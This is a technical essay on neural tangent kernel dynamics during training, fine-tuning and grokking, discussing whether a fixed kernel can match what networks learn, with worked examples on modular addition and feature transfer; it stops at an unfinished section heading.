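Take a fixed set of inputs and compute their Gram matrix at two moments, giving G and G'. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, define the distance between the two kernels as

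1 − ⟨G, G'⟩/(‖G‖‖G'‖),

where ⟨G, G'⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖G‖² is ⟨G, G⟩. For example, suppose two inputs each have a score of 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other. If training triples all the scores, the distance is 0. If it changes the score between the two inputs from 0.5 to −0.5 and leaves the rest alone, the distance is 1 − 1.5/2.5 = 0.4.

The measure ignores the kernel's overall size, which doesn't affect the function that kernel regression without a ridge penalty finally learns. Tripling the kernel makes training three times as fast but leads to the same function.

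The distance does not show whether the change was useful, so researchers also test how well each kernel predicts. One way is to stop ordinary training at some point, replace the network with its linear expansion at the current weights, and train the linear model from there. Another is to keep only the kernel and fit kernel regression from scratch. The first method gives the kernel an advantage because the linear model starts with everything the network has already learned.

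### The first few epochs

Fort and colleagues used the first method. They trained a 20-layer residual network for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They switched to linearised training at various epochs and recorded the lowest test error it reached. Switching at epoch 0 amounts to using the kernel of the untrained network. Switching after only three or four epochs gave a third or less of the error from switching at epoch 0. Switching somewhere between epochs 30 and 90 gave about the same error as 200 epochs of ordinary training.

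The kernel changed fastest at the start. Its speed, measured as the distance it moved in 0.4 epochs, dropped sharply within a few epochs and then levelled off at a low value above zero. The pattern was the same with a constant learning rate, so the slowdown was not just an effect of lowering the learning rate during training, as developers often do.

Fort and colleagues copied a network at different points in training, then trained the two copies separately with different random batches. They measured the error along the straight line between the copies' final weights. When they made the copies at the start of training, the error rose steeply between the endpoints, so the copies had reached separate solutions. This barrier almost disappeared if they waited two or three epochs before copying. The kernel's rate of change fell along with the barrier, so the kernel changed fastest while random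 batches could still send the network to a different solution.

The limit theorem requires small learning rates as well as large widths, so large steps could have caused the difference between the network and its linear version. To test this, Fort and colleagues also trained the real network at a very low learning rate after the switch. It still reached a lower error than the linear model if the switch came in the first few epochs. When the switch came later, the two did about equally well. A slowly trained network of ordinary width is therefore close to linear later in training, but not at the beginning, when the kernel improves most.

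### Does the improvement slow down?

Vyas and colleagues disputed the idea that the kernel changes quickly and then enters a slower phase. They trained their Myrtle network on 64,000 images of dogs and horses, extracted the kernel at various points in training, and fitted each one to all 64,000 images from scratch. For about the first 140 batches, or half an epoch, the kernel hardly improved and the network did about as well as its initial kernel. After that, the kernel's test error fell along a nearly straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. It was still falling along that line after 32 epochs, when the training error had dropped below 5% and the measurements stopped.

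A straight line on such a plot is a power law, which looks like a fast phase followed by a slow one on ordinary axes. For illustration, suppose that the error is 20% after one epoch and falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of epochs:

| Epoch | Error | Average improvement per epoch since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | |
| 4 | 10% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 5% | 0.4 points |
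| 64 | 2.5% | 0.05 points |

The error halves every time the number of epochs quadruples, with no abrupt change at any epoch. But a plot of the error against the number of epochs would show a steep drop and then an almost flat line. Vyas and colleagues say this is why their results are compatible with the earlier ones.

This probably explains the disagreement about how well the kernels predict. It does not rule out a distinct early phase, because Vyas and colleagues did not repeat the measurements of the barrier between copies or of the kernel's speed. A power law also does not obviously explain why the speed levelled off.

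The two groups also tested their kernels differently. Fort and colleagues' linear models started from the network's outputs at the time of the switch, so a later switch made it easier to match the fully trained network. If they had switched at epoch 200, the linear model would have started with the finished network's predictions, however bad its kernel was. The range of 15% to 45% may therefore make the kernel alone seem good enough earlier than it is.

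### Kernels from different amounts of data

In *Properties of the After Kernel* (2021), Philip Long introduced the term "after-kernel" for the empirical NTK at the end of training. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of images, up to about a million, and fitted each network's after-kernel to only 500 images. The more images the network had trained on, the lower the kernel's test error. Because all the kernels were fitted to the same number of images, the improvement came from the kernels themselves.

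They then fitted the after-kernels of networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images to training sets of different sizes. The data-scaling exponents were 0.103 and 0.097, compared with 0.185 for the untrained network's kernel and 0.307 for the network itself. At those rates, halving the error takes roughly 800 and 1,300 times as much data with the after-kernels, and about 10 times as much with the network.

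These kernels can perform well despite their low exponents. The one from 64,000 images did better than the one from 16,000. An after-kernel already contains much of what its network learned, so it probably does well with few examples and gains less from more. But it is fixed once extracted, while a network that trains on all the new data can keep changing its features and eventually overtakes any kernel taken from a smaller training set.

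Fort and colleagues asked a different question. They kept the training set fixed and looked for when the kernel becomes good enough for that set. Vyas and colleagues found a similar match when they kept the amount of data the same. The after-kernel of a network trained on n images, when fitted to n images, had about the same error as the network, whether they reused the original images or took n new ones. Both results can therefore hold, because each training set can have its own good kernel even if no single kernel stays good as the training set grows.

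### The empirical NTK hypothesis

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) describes a more general idea that some researchers call the empirical NTK hypothesis. It holds that kernel regression with the empirical NTK closely approximates the function a network has learned by the end of training, even if the network was not in the lazy regime. The match that Vyas and colleagues found supports this hypothesis. In Long's experiments, however, a support vector machine using the after-kernel had a much lower test error than the network for much of training, though the network eventually caught up.

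The hypothesis cannot be exactly true in general. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) gives a formula for the trained network in which the kernels from every moment of training contribute, so the result is not always a weighted sum of after-kernel values. A case with a single training input x₁ makes this easy to see. Let its label be 1 and let the network's output start at zero everywhere. While the output at x₁ rises, the output at another input x rises r times as fast, where

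r = Kₜ(x, x₁)/Kₜ(x₁, x₁).

Suppose r is 0.5 until the output at x₁ reaches 0.5, and then the kernel changes so that r is 0. The output at x rises to 0.25 before the change and stays there. Regression would predict 0.5 at x with the initial kernel and 0 with the after-kernel. The network's output differs from both predictions because it learned half of the label under each kernel.

The after-kernel gives the right answer if r reaches its final value before the network has fitted much of the label. The kernel can keep growing after that, as long as r stays the same. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* reports that regression with the after-kernel often models a network's predictions well, so the error from early training seems to be small in many cases.

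### Transformers and wide networks

These measurements are hard to repeat on large transformers. Lin calculates that for a model with 100 million parameters, storing the gradients for 1,000 inputs and 100 classes would take 40,000 gigabytes. Computing only the product of the kernel with chosen vectors avoids storing them. Lin used this method to analyse Gemma-3-270M, a pretrained language model. *The Global Empirical NTK* (Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) used it to analyse a related kernel for the internal states of Pythia language models with up to 410 million parameters. Both analyses of pretrained models look at a single moment, so they do not show how much the kernels changed during pretraining.

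In *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the kernel of a vision transformer through 800 epochs of training. The kernel's difference from a reference kernel, which their theory treats as the end point of training, fell sharply in the first 50 epochs and then stayed near zero. From epoch 219 onward, the Gram matrices looked almost identical. The learning rate was still close to 90% of its peak at that point, so its later decline cannot explain why the kernel had settled.

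However, the measurement used only ten training inputs, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the kernel as a predictor. They also plotted the difference directly, so the objection about logarithmic axes applies here too. A small remaining difference could matter for accuracy.

A kernel can also change late, after the network already fits its training data perfectly. Lin trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 29, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 29. The network fitted all its training examples early, but its test accuracy stayed near zero until it suddenly rose to 100% between epochs 75 and 100, a pattern called grokking. An important group of the kernel's eigenvectors moved towards the functions that the finished network uses, and moved fastest at around epoch 75.

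Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, studied how the kernel's change during training depends on network width. They trained fully connected networks with three and four layers on small images and measured the kernel's trace, the sum of the scores K(x, x) over a set of inputs. The trace rose throughout training. In the experiments with different widths, after an initial phase, it rose by about the same amount each time the training loss fell by a given percentage. Relative to the starting trace, the increase was smaller in wider networks. It scaled as the width to the power −0.7 or −0.8, so doubling the width reduced it by about 40%.

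A growing trace could mean only that training speeds up, so Nikolaou and colleagues also measured the effective rank, which is roughly the number of eigenvectors that matter in the kernel. The effective rank at the end of training increased with network width, then levelled off at a width of about 500 for images of handwritten digits and clothing and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10. In most cases, this was near the width at which the relative change in the trace began to shrink. They interpret the levelling off as the start of kernel-like behaviour, and point out that some layers in large language models are more than ten times as wide, such as those in Mistral-7B with a width of 14,336.

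This comparison is weak evidence about language models. The experiments that varied width used small training sets, and the width at which a network starts to behave like a kernel method grows with the amount of data. Language models train on far more data and are much deeper. Nikolaou and colleagues say that the numbers do not carry over directly to transformers.

### Why a kernel that settles late is not a fixed kernel

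If the kernel stops changing after a quarter of training, it may be useful to describe the remaining three quarters as kernel learning, and theorists could analyse those epochs that way. But this doesn't support claim 3, that a fixed kernel can efficiently learn whatever a network can, because by then training has already used the labels to shape the kernel. A kernel method could start with the settled kernel, but so far the only way to get that kernel has been to train the network.

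The tangent kernel also stops changing when training converges and the weights stop moving, however much it changed earlier. A kernel that settles therefore supports the claim only if it was good enough from the start. The threefold improvement within a few epochs shows that this was not true in Fort and colleagues' networks.

### Fine-tuning

It is more plausible that the kernel stays fixed when training starts from a pretrained model. If fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, the model stays close to its linear expansion at the pretrained weights, and it trains like kernel regression with the pretrained model's tangent kernel. There is some reason to expect small changes, since fine-tuning usually lasts only two to five epochs and the model may already be able to do most of the task.

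Whether the kernel stays fixed during fine-tuning depends on how we present the task. Suppose we want a language model to decide whether film reviews are positive. We could attach a new output layer with random weights, but the model's first predictions would be useless. In prompt-based fine-tuning, we instead add words such as "The film was" to each review and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "great" and "terrible" as the next word. This lets the model use its pretrained output layer, so its first predictions may already be quite good.

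*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi et al., 2022) showed both theoretically and experimentally that prompt-based fine-tuning behaves as a kernel predicts, according to the summary in Tomihari's *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026). The theory assumes that pretraining is closely enough related to the new task that the pretrained model's gradient on it goes to zero as the model gets wider, which means that little is left to learn. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the kernel picture to hold for tasks that the pretrained model can barely do.

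In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) remove this assumption. They prove that if a transformer's pretraining began from random Gaussian weights and the model is wide enough, its kernel stays nearly constant during fine-tuning. The gap between the model and its linear expansion shrinks like one over the square root of the width, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that if fine-tuning stops at the right time, the expected squared error is at most on the order of 1/√n for n examples. The speed of learning depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall, which may explain why a few epochs are often enough.

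The proof covers regression by gradient descent and scales the attention scores differently from ordinary transformers. A more serious problem is that Sun and Raskutti take the limiting kernel to depend on the network's structure and not on its training data. If that is so, pretraining improves the model's starting function but leaves its kernel the same as a random network's. The theorem can then explain why fine-tuning is fast when the pretrained model is already close to the target, but not why a pretrained kernel would be better than a random one.

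### A kernel that changes only in size

Real language models are not wide enough for their kernels to stay exactly constant. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but that its direction stays very stable. Its values grow or shrink together and keep about the same relative sizes.

If the kernel changes only in size, the initial kernel still determines the path of training. Suppose Kₜ = c(t)K₀, where c(t) is a positive number. Every output then changes c(t) times as fast as it would under K₀, so the model passes through the same functions at a different speed. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* uses this argument to justify using the kernel from the start of fine-tuning to choose additional training data. It interprets the result to mean that fine-tuning mostly amplifies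 features the model already has.

Ren and Sutherland (2025) use the kernel in a way that does not require it to be constant. They ask how one training step on an input x changes the model's predictions at another input x'. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies their method to models that refuse harmless requests, gives the formula

change in log-probabilities at x' ≈ −η A(x') Kₜ(x', x) G(x, y).

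Here η is the learning rate and G is the slope of the loss with respect to the logits, the model's outputs before the softmax. The empirical NTK, Kₜ, determines how a training step on x affects the logits at x', and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The formula holds for a single small step of any network, so using it does not require assuming that the kernel stays fixed during training.

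Conclusions about a whole fine-tuning run depend on how Kₜ changes. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned, which is a weaker condition than a constant kernel. Their result agrees with the finding about the kernel's direction.

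Tomihari notes that Ren and Sutherland also used their framework to explain a "squeezing effect" in direct preference optimisation, a method that raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and one training step pushes down the third. If each logit responds only to its own slope and the learning rate times the kernel is 1, the logits change by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99. The new probabilities are 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second token has lost more than half of its probability although no training example penalised it, and the most likely token has gained what the other two lost. The softmax causes this, so it would happen whether or not the kernel stayed fixed afterwards.

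### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates responses, and training raises the probability of those that receive high rewards. Tomihari analyses this training with the empirical NTK at each step and splits the kernel into two parts. One part is the inner product of the last hidden layer's activations in two contexts. The other comes from the gradients of those activations and depends on the output layer's weights.

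The first part of the kernel is a rather crude measure of similarity. The activation vectors for different samples had an average cosine of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. If two activation vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.61, this part raises a rewarded token's logit in the second context by 61% as much as in the first, even if the contexts have little to do with each other. Tomihari proves that when these inner products are never negative, the first part of a rewarded update always raises the sampled token's logit the most. Since the model tends to sample tokens to which it already assigns high probability, it becomes more confident. This may explain why models often give less varied responses after reinforcement learning.

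To distinguish between contexts more finely, the model has to rely on the second part of the kernel. This part depends on the output layer, which Tomihari found finished changing earlier in training than the other layers. The kernel must therefore change too. The measurement compares each layer with its own final change, so it doesn't show how much the kernel changes. But Tomihari's account of reinforcement learning relies on a kernel that adapts. The training method that follows from this account trains the output layer first, which is meant to make the kernel more informative early on.

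### Where the fine-tuning kernel comes from

The pretrained model's kernel can count as a fixed kernel for the fine-tuning task alone, because it exists before anyone uses the new labels. When that kernel stays nearly constant during fine-tuning, the model trains approximately like a kernel method, so a version of claim 2 is true in those cases. Simon and colleagues made the same exception when they wrote that most tasks need feature learning.

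But this kernel depends on the pretrained weights, not just the architecture. Pretraining uses labels too, since the label at each position in a text is the token that comes next. Someone who wanted to replace fine-tuning with kernel regression would still have to pretrain the network to obtain the kernel.

The success of kernel methods in fine-tuning may even be evidence against the kernel picture of pretraining, since Yang and Hu proved that pretraining is useless in the kernel regime. If learning a new task takes far fewer examples with a pretrained model's kernel than with the kernel of the same model with random weights, pretraining must have changed the kernel in a useful way. For example, if we pretrain one copy of a transformer on French novels and another on computer code, fine-tuning them on the same hundred examples will generally involve two different kernels, even though their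 shared architecture has a single infinite-width NTK.

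## Which learned features are missing from the initial kernel?

If pretraining improves a network's kernel, the trained network must contain something useful that the untrained one lacked. Researchers have identified what that is in a few small models.

An infinitely wide layer of random neurons already contains every possible neuron, as Sernau argues, so its kernel rarely lacks a feature altogether. But the kernel may give a useful feature no more weight than each of a million useless ones, and learning that feature then takes so much data that it is missing for practical purposes.

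### Word embeddings

Word2Vec is an early method of pretraining on text. A small network receives the words around a gap in a sentence and learns to distinguish the missing word from randomly chosen ones. The hidden layer's activations for a single word are then used as that word's embedding, a vector that should lie close to the vectors of similar words.

Yang and Hu tested such embeddings on analogies like "what is to a queen as a man is to a woman?". They took the vector for "man", subtracted the one for "woman" and added the one for "queen". The answer was the word whose vector had the largest inner product with the result, and only "king" counted as correct. They trained networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity on two extracts from Wikipedia, text8 and the larger fil9. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

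| Model | text8 | fil9 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel limit | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Network with 256 hidden neurons | 41.58 | 54.24 |
| Network with 1,024 hidden neurons | 42.56 | 55.69 |
| Feature-learning limit | 43.31 | 56.45 |

The zeros follow from the theory because the embeddings stay at their random starting values in the kernel limit, so answering an analogy amounts to picking at random from the vocabulary, which has about 71,000 words for text8. Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* shows the same contrast in a plot of the embeddings of American cities and states. The two groups are mixed in the kernel limit, partly separate in a network with 64 hidden neurons, and clearly separate in the feature-learning limit.

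The test puts the kernel limit at a disadvantage because it uses only the hidden layer, which cannot change in that limit. The network's outputs do change, so each word would end up with its own list of output scores, reflecting the words that occur near it, and one could try the same arithmetic on those lists. The experiment therefore shows that the hidden layer of a kernel-regime network learns no useful embeddings, but it doesn't show that kernel methods cannot solve analogies.

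### Recognising characters from one example

In their second experiment, Yang and Hu measured predictions, which makes the comparison fairer. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. In each task, the network gets one labelled drawing of each of five random characters and has to classify new drawings of the same five. Yang and Hu pretrained on many such tasks with MAML, a method that looks for starting weights that let the network learn a new task in a few gradient steps.

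Guessing gives 20% accuracy. The kernel limit reached 41.7%, while a network with only eight hidden neurons reached 64.5%. Wider networks approached the accuracy of the feature-learning limit, which was above 64.5%.

These networks again had no nonlinearity, so all of them, including the kernel limit, can compute only linear functions of the pixels. The gap must therefore come from how well they adapt to a new task. If the hidden layer multiplies each image by a matrix U, the kernel for training the output layer on images x and x' is (Ux)·(Ux'). With infinitely many random neurons, this is proportional to x·x', which compares the two images pixel by pixel. Pretraining changes U so that some patterns of pixels count for more than others. The features that the initial kernel lacks are these better-weighted combinations of pixels, which can give two people's drawings of the same character a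 higher kernel value.

The feature-learning limit of the linear network also beat the kernel limits of a ReLU network, so learning these combinations mattered more than having a nonlinearity. But Yang and Hu did not try a kernel designed for images, such as a convolutional one, so the result counts more against claim 2, that real networks behave nearly as the kernel limit predicts, than against claim 3, which allows any fixed kernel.

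They used linear networks because the computation needed for the exact feature-learning limit of a nonlinear network can grow exponentially with the number of training steps. *Efficient Computation of Deep Nonlinear Infinite-Width Neural Networks that Learn Features* slightly changes gradient descent so that the limit can be computed efficiently for deep nonlinear networks. On CIFAR-10 and Omniglot, this limit outperformed ordinary finite networks, which the NTK had failed to match.

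### How a network adds on a clock

Modular addition allows a more complete account, because researchers know how the trained network computes its answer. Lin's network, for example, adds numbers modulo p = 29, so that 20 + 15 gives 6. It receives each number as a list of 29 entries, with a 1 in that number's position and 0 elsewhere, an encoding that doesn't indicate that 7 comes after 6. It then scores each of the 29 possible answers.

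Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) proposes a minimal network for the task, with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. After training, the input to each hidden neuron is roughly a wave in a plus a wave in b, such as cos(2πka/29) + cos(2πkb/29), with shifts that vary from neuron to neuron. The whole number k is the wave's frequency, and the waves are called Fourier features. Squaring the sum produces a product of two waves, and

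2 cos(u) cos(v) = cos(u + v) + cos(u − v),

so the hidden layer's output contains waves in a + b. The output layer combines them so that the score for an answer c is close to

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/29), with k running from 1 to 14.

For the right answer, every cosine is 1 and the score is 14. For any wrong answer, the cosines add up to −½.

### What the untrained kernel contains instead

Lin gives a formula for this network's tangent kernel. For a wide, untrained network, the formula implies that the kernel's score for two examples depends only on how many numbers they share. The pair (3, 5) is somewhat similar to (3, 20), because both start with 3. But it is no more similar to (4, 4) than to any other pair that shares neither number, even though both pairs sum to 8.

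There are 29² = 841 possible pairs (a, b), so the functions of a and b form a space of 841 dimensions. Functions of a alone or b alone have large eigenvalues under this kernel. The functions that depend on how a and b combine span 28² = 784 dimensions, and all have the same smaller eigenvalue. The waves in a + b span only 28 of these dimensions, and the kernel gives them no more weight than the rest.

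The functions with large eigenvalues push the predictions in the wrong direction. With p = 5, a training set might contain every pair except (2, 4), whose answer is 1. The training examples that start with 2 have the answers 2, 3, 4 and 0, and those that end with 4 have the answers 4, 0, 2 and 3. Every wrong answer therefore appears twice among the examples similar to (2, 4), and the right answer never appears, so kernel regression ranks the right answer last. This fits the near-zero test accuracy of Lin's network early in training, when guessing would have given about 3%.

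### Grokking as a late exit from the lazy regime

Power and co-authors discovered grokking, the delayed jump in test accuracy, in 2022. To explain it, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues propose in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that the network first fits its training examples much as kernel regression with its initial kernel would, which gives poor predictions on new inputs. It learns features that generalise only later, when the training error is already low.

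A simple example is a two-layer network learning the function ½(β·x)², where β is an unknown direction in D dimensions. Each neuron applies h + εh²/2 to its input h, and ε controls how much weight the initial kernel gives to quadratic functions. In that kernel, linear functions have eigenvalue 1/D and quadratic ones have eigenvalue 2ε/D². With D = 100 and ε = 0.1, these eigenvalues are 0.01 and 0.00002. The target is quadratic, so the kernel needs on the order of 1/0.00002 = 50,000 examples to learn it. A network that learns features needs a number of examples roughly proportional to D.

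Between those two amounts of data, the network can grok. It first fits the labels partly with a linear function, which is useless for this target and raises the test error. Its kernel also contains the term (x·x')(xᵀMx'), where M is the average of wwᵀ over the neurons' weight vectors w. M starts as the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. During training it stretches along β, the single direction missing from the initial kernel as a feature, and the test error falls.

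If this account is right, making training lazier should lengthen the delay. Kumar and colleagues tested this by varying α, the constant that multiplies the network's output. A large α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. Adjusting α also worked for handwritten digits and for a one-layer transformer that Nanda and co-authors had trained on modular addition. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation between grokking and changes in the kernel, because they change the supposed cause directly.

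Earlier explanations of grokking relied on weight decay gradually shrinking the weights. Kumar and colleagues found grokking in a network that learned modular addition by plain gradient descent without weight decay, and its weights grew. They argue that large starting weights cause grokking because they make training lazy. But they don't derive how long the delay before the network generalises should last, and they say that weight decay and adaptive optimisers such as Adam may well amplify the effect.

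*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses the two phases mathematically. Training quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards the feature-learning one while still fitting the training data. Weight decay can trigger or speed up the second phase, and without it the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size in delayed generalisation as unclear.

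### How much data modular addition takes

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that so many different architectures fail at modular addition in the first phase because the task is hard for every permutation-equivariant kernel. A kernel is permutation-equivariant if renaming the numbers, such as swapping 3 and 17 in every example, leaves its scores unchanged. The tangent kernels of ordinary networks have this property on average over random starting weights, because each number has its own input and the starting weights for every input are drawn from the same distribution.

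Such a kernel provably needs a constant fraction of all possible examples. In one version of the task, the input is one of p³ triples (a, b, c), and the network has to indicate whether a + b gives c. If the kernel is trained on less than some fixed fraction of these triples, its expected squared error is at least half that of always predicting zero.

A two-layer network can learn from far fewer examples. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that if the network fits all its training examples with its largest weight about as small as possible, its error is low once the number of examples is well above p². Multiplying p by 10 therefore multiplies the data needed by about 100 for the network, up to logarithmic factors, and by 1,000 for the kernel. They did not prove that gradient descent finds such weights, but it did in their experiments when they added a small penalty on the largest weight.

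In the more usual version, the network receives a and b and chooses among p answers. The kernel again needs a constant fraction of the p² pairs to get a low squared error, while the network needs about p^(5/3) pairs to classify well. If p grows eightfold, the kernel needs 64 times as many pairs and the network 32 times as many. The two bounds are not directly comparable, because a kernel with a large squared error could still give the right answer the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a similar lower bound holds for classification errors.

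They also proved that the network's initial kernel can fit the training examples exactly if the network is moderately wide. A network in the lazy regime can therefore memorise these examples but not generalise from them, as happens in the first phase of grokking. In their experiments, the tangent kernel changed very little until the network had fitted its training data, and then changed drastically. Smaller starting weights reduced or removed the delay in generalisation, but also slowed training.

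Does this refute claim 3? Anyone who knows that the task is addition can build a fixed kernel that compares a + b with a' + b'. With that kernel, one example of each sum is enough. But if someone scrambles the names of the numbers in the addition table without revealing the new order, the kernel will compare the wrong sums. The network is unaffected, because its encoding never contained the order.

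No other fixed kernel avoids this problem. Mohamadi and colleagues' theorem also covers kernels chosen at random, independently of the data, and any fixed kernel becomes permutation-equivariant in this sense if we scramble the numbers at random before applying it. On average over the scrambled tables, every fixed kernel therefore has a large squared error unless it sees a constant fraction of the examples. This makes modular addition a more natural example than biased parities of a problem where networks beat all fixed kernels, although the evidence that networks succeed is still partly experimental.

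### Finding the features in the trained kernel

Grokking changes the tangent kernel, so the new features should appear there. Lin looked for them in the after-kernel's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every input in the dataset. In the squaring network with p = 29, the spectrum has two groups of 56 large eigenvalues, each followed by a sharp drop.

The first group matches the waves in a and in b, and the second matches the waves in a + b and in a − b. Lin scored the overlap with each family of waves on a scale where 28 is a perfect match. The first group scored 27.5 for the waves in a, and the second scored 26.5 for the waves in a + b. Random vectors scored about 1.8.

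The initial kernel already matches the first group before training. This match shows only that the kernel favours functions of a alone, because waves of all 14 frequencies together can produce any function of a with mean zero. The kernel would look the same if the addition table were scrambled and the network needed differently ordered waves. Lin's suggestion that one might have predicted from the match that the network would use Fourier features therefore seems too strong. The second group is more informative, because functions of a + b are a small part of the 784-dimensional space to which the initial kernel gives equal weight. The overlap with these functions was small at the start and rose during training.

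Transformers use only a few frequencies for this task, and which ones depends on the random initialization. In the one-layer transformer that Lin analysed, they were 1 and 12. These two are enough to pick out the right answer, because if both count equally, it scores 2 and the closest wrong answers score about 1.4. Lin computed a separate kernel for each layer's parameters. The top five eigenvectors of the output layer's kernel contained the waves in a + b at these two frequencies almost perfectly, with an overlap of 3.97 out of 4. This overlap rose as the network grokked, most quickly around the time test accuracy began to improve.

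The full list of features in the pretrained language model Gemma-3-270M is unknown, so Lin used grammar as a substitute. The dataset had 1,024 passages from a collection of simple stories, with labels for the grammatical properties of the model's predicted next word, such as whether it was a noun or a past-tense verb. Lin compared the top 25 kernel eigenvectors at each layer with the top 25 principal components of the activations. The score is the probability that a random passage with a given property ranks above a random passage without it, so 0.5 is chance.

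| Property of the predicted word | Best kernel eigenvector | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Adverb | 0.838 | 0.789 |
| Determiner (such as "the") | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel eigenvectors did better on 13 of the 14 properties, all except third person. So the after-kernel of a real language model contains directions that correspond to grammar. Lin did not run the same test on an untrained Gemma, so we don't know whether the initial kernel had them too. Lin describes all these results as correlational. Nobody has yet shown that changing one of these directions changes the model's behaviour in the way its interpretation predicts.

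### What can a fixed kernel pass on to a new task?

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a LessWrong post, develops Yang and Hu's point about pretraining into a broader argument against the kernel picture. According to the post, pretraining helps because neurons learn to detect things that are useful for both the old and the new task, such as cars or elements of grammar. In the kernel limit, neurons don't change, so a car detector would have to exist among the random neurons from the start. A large enough network might contain one, but such neurons would be too rare to have much effect on the kernel.

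In the comments, the researcher John Wentworth accepted the proof that single neurons don't change but doubted the conclusion. Features may be combinations of many neurons, and a combination can change even if each neuron barely changes.

Some combinations of neurons do change substantially during training. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons with activations of about 1, and training changes each by about 0.01. If we add up the activations with random signs and divide by 100, the result is about 1 and changes by only about 0.01. But if we choose the signs so that the changes add up, the result changes by about 1. The post's author conceded this, and gave the example of weighting each neuron by the output's derivative with respect to it. That combination changes by about as much as the output does, so it mostly repeats what the network has learned about the old task and is not a new building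 block for other tasks.

In a very wide lazy network, principal component analysis would not pick out the combinations that had changed, though Wentworth expected it to. It finds the directions in which activations vary most, and the learned change is tiny compared with the initial variation. Yang and Hu used this kind of analysis to plot cities and states, and found no structure in the kernel limit.

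Wentworth also objected that a fixed kernel does not rule out transfer, because the network starts the second task with the function it learned in the first. This can speed up training. It can also change which function the network learns for the second task, since many functions fit the new examples.

The author agreed but called this the minimal kind of transfer, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose the first task taught the network a function g with an average square of 1. Training on the second task leaves the output at g for any input that has a kernel score of zero with all the new training examples.

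| True function for the new task | Squared error, starting from g | Squared error, starting from zero |
|---|---|---|
| g | 0 | 1 |
| Uncorrelated with g, same size | 2 | 1 |
| −g | 4 | 1 |

Starting from the old function helps if the new task is nearly the same as the old one. If the labels are reversed, it is worse than starting from scratch, even though both tasks need exactly the same features. A pretrained network that has learned to detect cats should be useful for finding photographs without cats, but a fixed kernel cannot transfer that kind of knowledge.

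Wentworth still doubted that good performance and transfer could have unrelated causes, as they would if kernels explained everything important about how networks perform on their original task but could not explain transfer. This inference is reasonable, but the premise that kernels explain everything important about performance on the original task looks wrong. In a study the author cited, kernel regression with a finite network's initial kernel did worse than the trained network by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on a subset of ImageNet. Wentworth then moved moderately towards the author's view.

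Wentworth also found a study by Maddox and co-authors in which transfer with a tangent kernel seemed to work. But they had first trained the network on another task, and they used the trained network's kernel. According to a footnote, this training was unnecessary in theory but useful in practice for learning good representations.

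## Does a kernel that depends on the training data save the claim?

On some problems, every kernel chosen without using the labels fails. A defender of the kernel view can respond by letting training shape the kernel. The broadest attempt is Domingos's *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, which derives a kernel formula for networks of any width and design. Other researchers have designed kernel methods that adapt to the labels.

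### Adding up the changes during training

The derivation starts from the training equation for very small steps. At time t, the output at x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ sᵢ(t)Kₜ(x, xᵢ),

where Kₜ is the empirical NTK at that moment and sᵢ(t) is the slope of the loss on training example i. For squared loss, this slope is the current error, f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives

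f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫sᵢ(t)Kₜ(x, xᵢ)dt,

where f₀ is the untrained network's output. Each training example now has its own term, but the slope and the kernel are inside the same integral. To separate them, Domingos defines the path kernel

P(x, x') = ∫Kₜ(x, x')dt

and multiplies and divides each term by P(x, xᵢ). The result is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x)P(x, xᵢ), with aᵢ(x) = −∫sᵢ(t)Kₜ(x, xᵢ)dt / P(x, xᵢ).

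The path kernel is a valid kernel because a sum of kernels is a kernel. The coefficient aᵢ(x) is the negative of the average slope, weighted toward moments when the network treated x and xᵢ as similar.

If Kₜ never changes, it cancels out of aᵢ(x), and each training example has a single coefficient. The formula then describes an ordinary kernel method plus the initial output. If Kₜ changes, the coefficients depend on x, the input we want a prediction for.

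### Coefficients that change with the input

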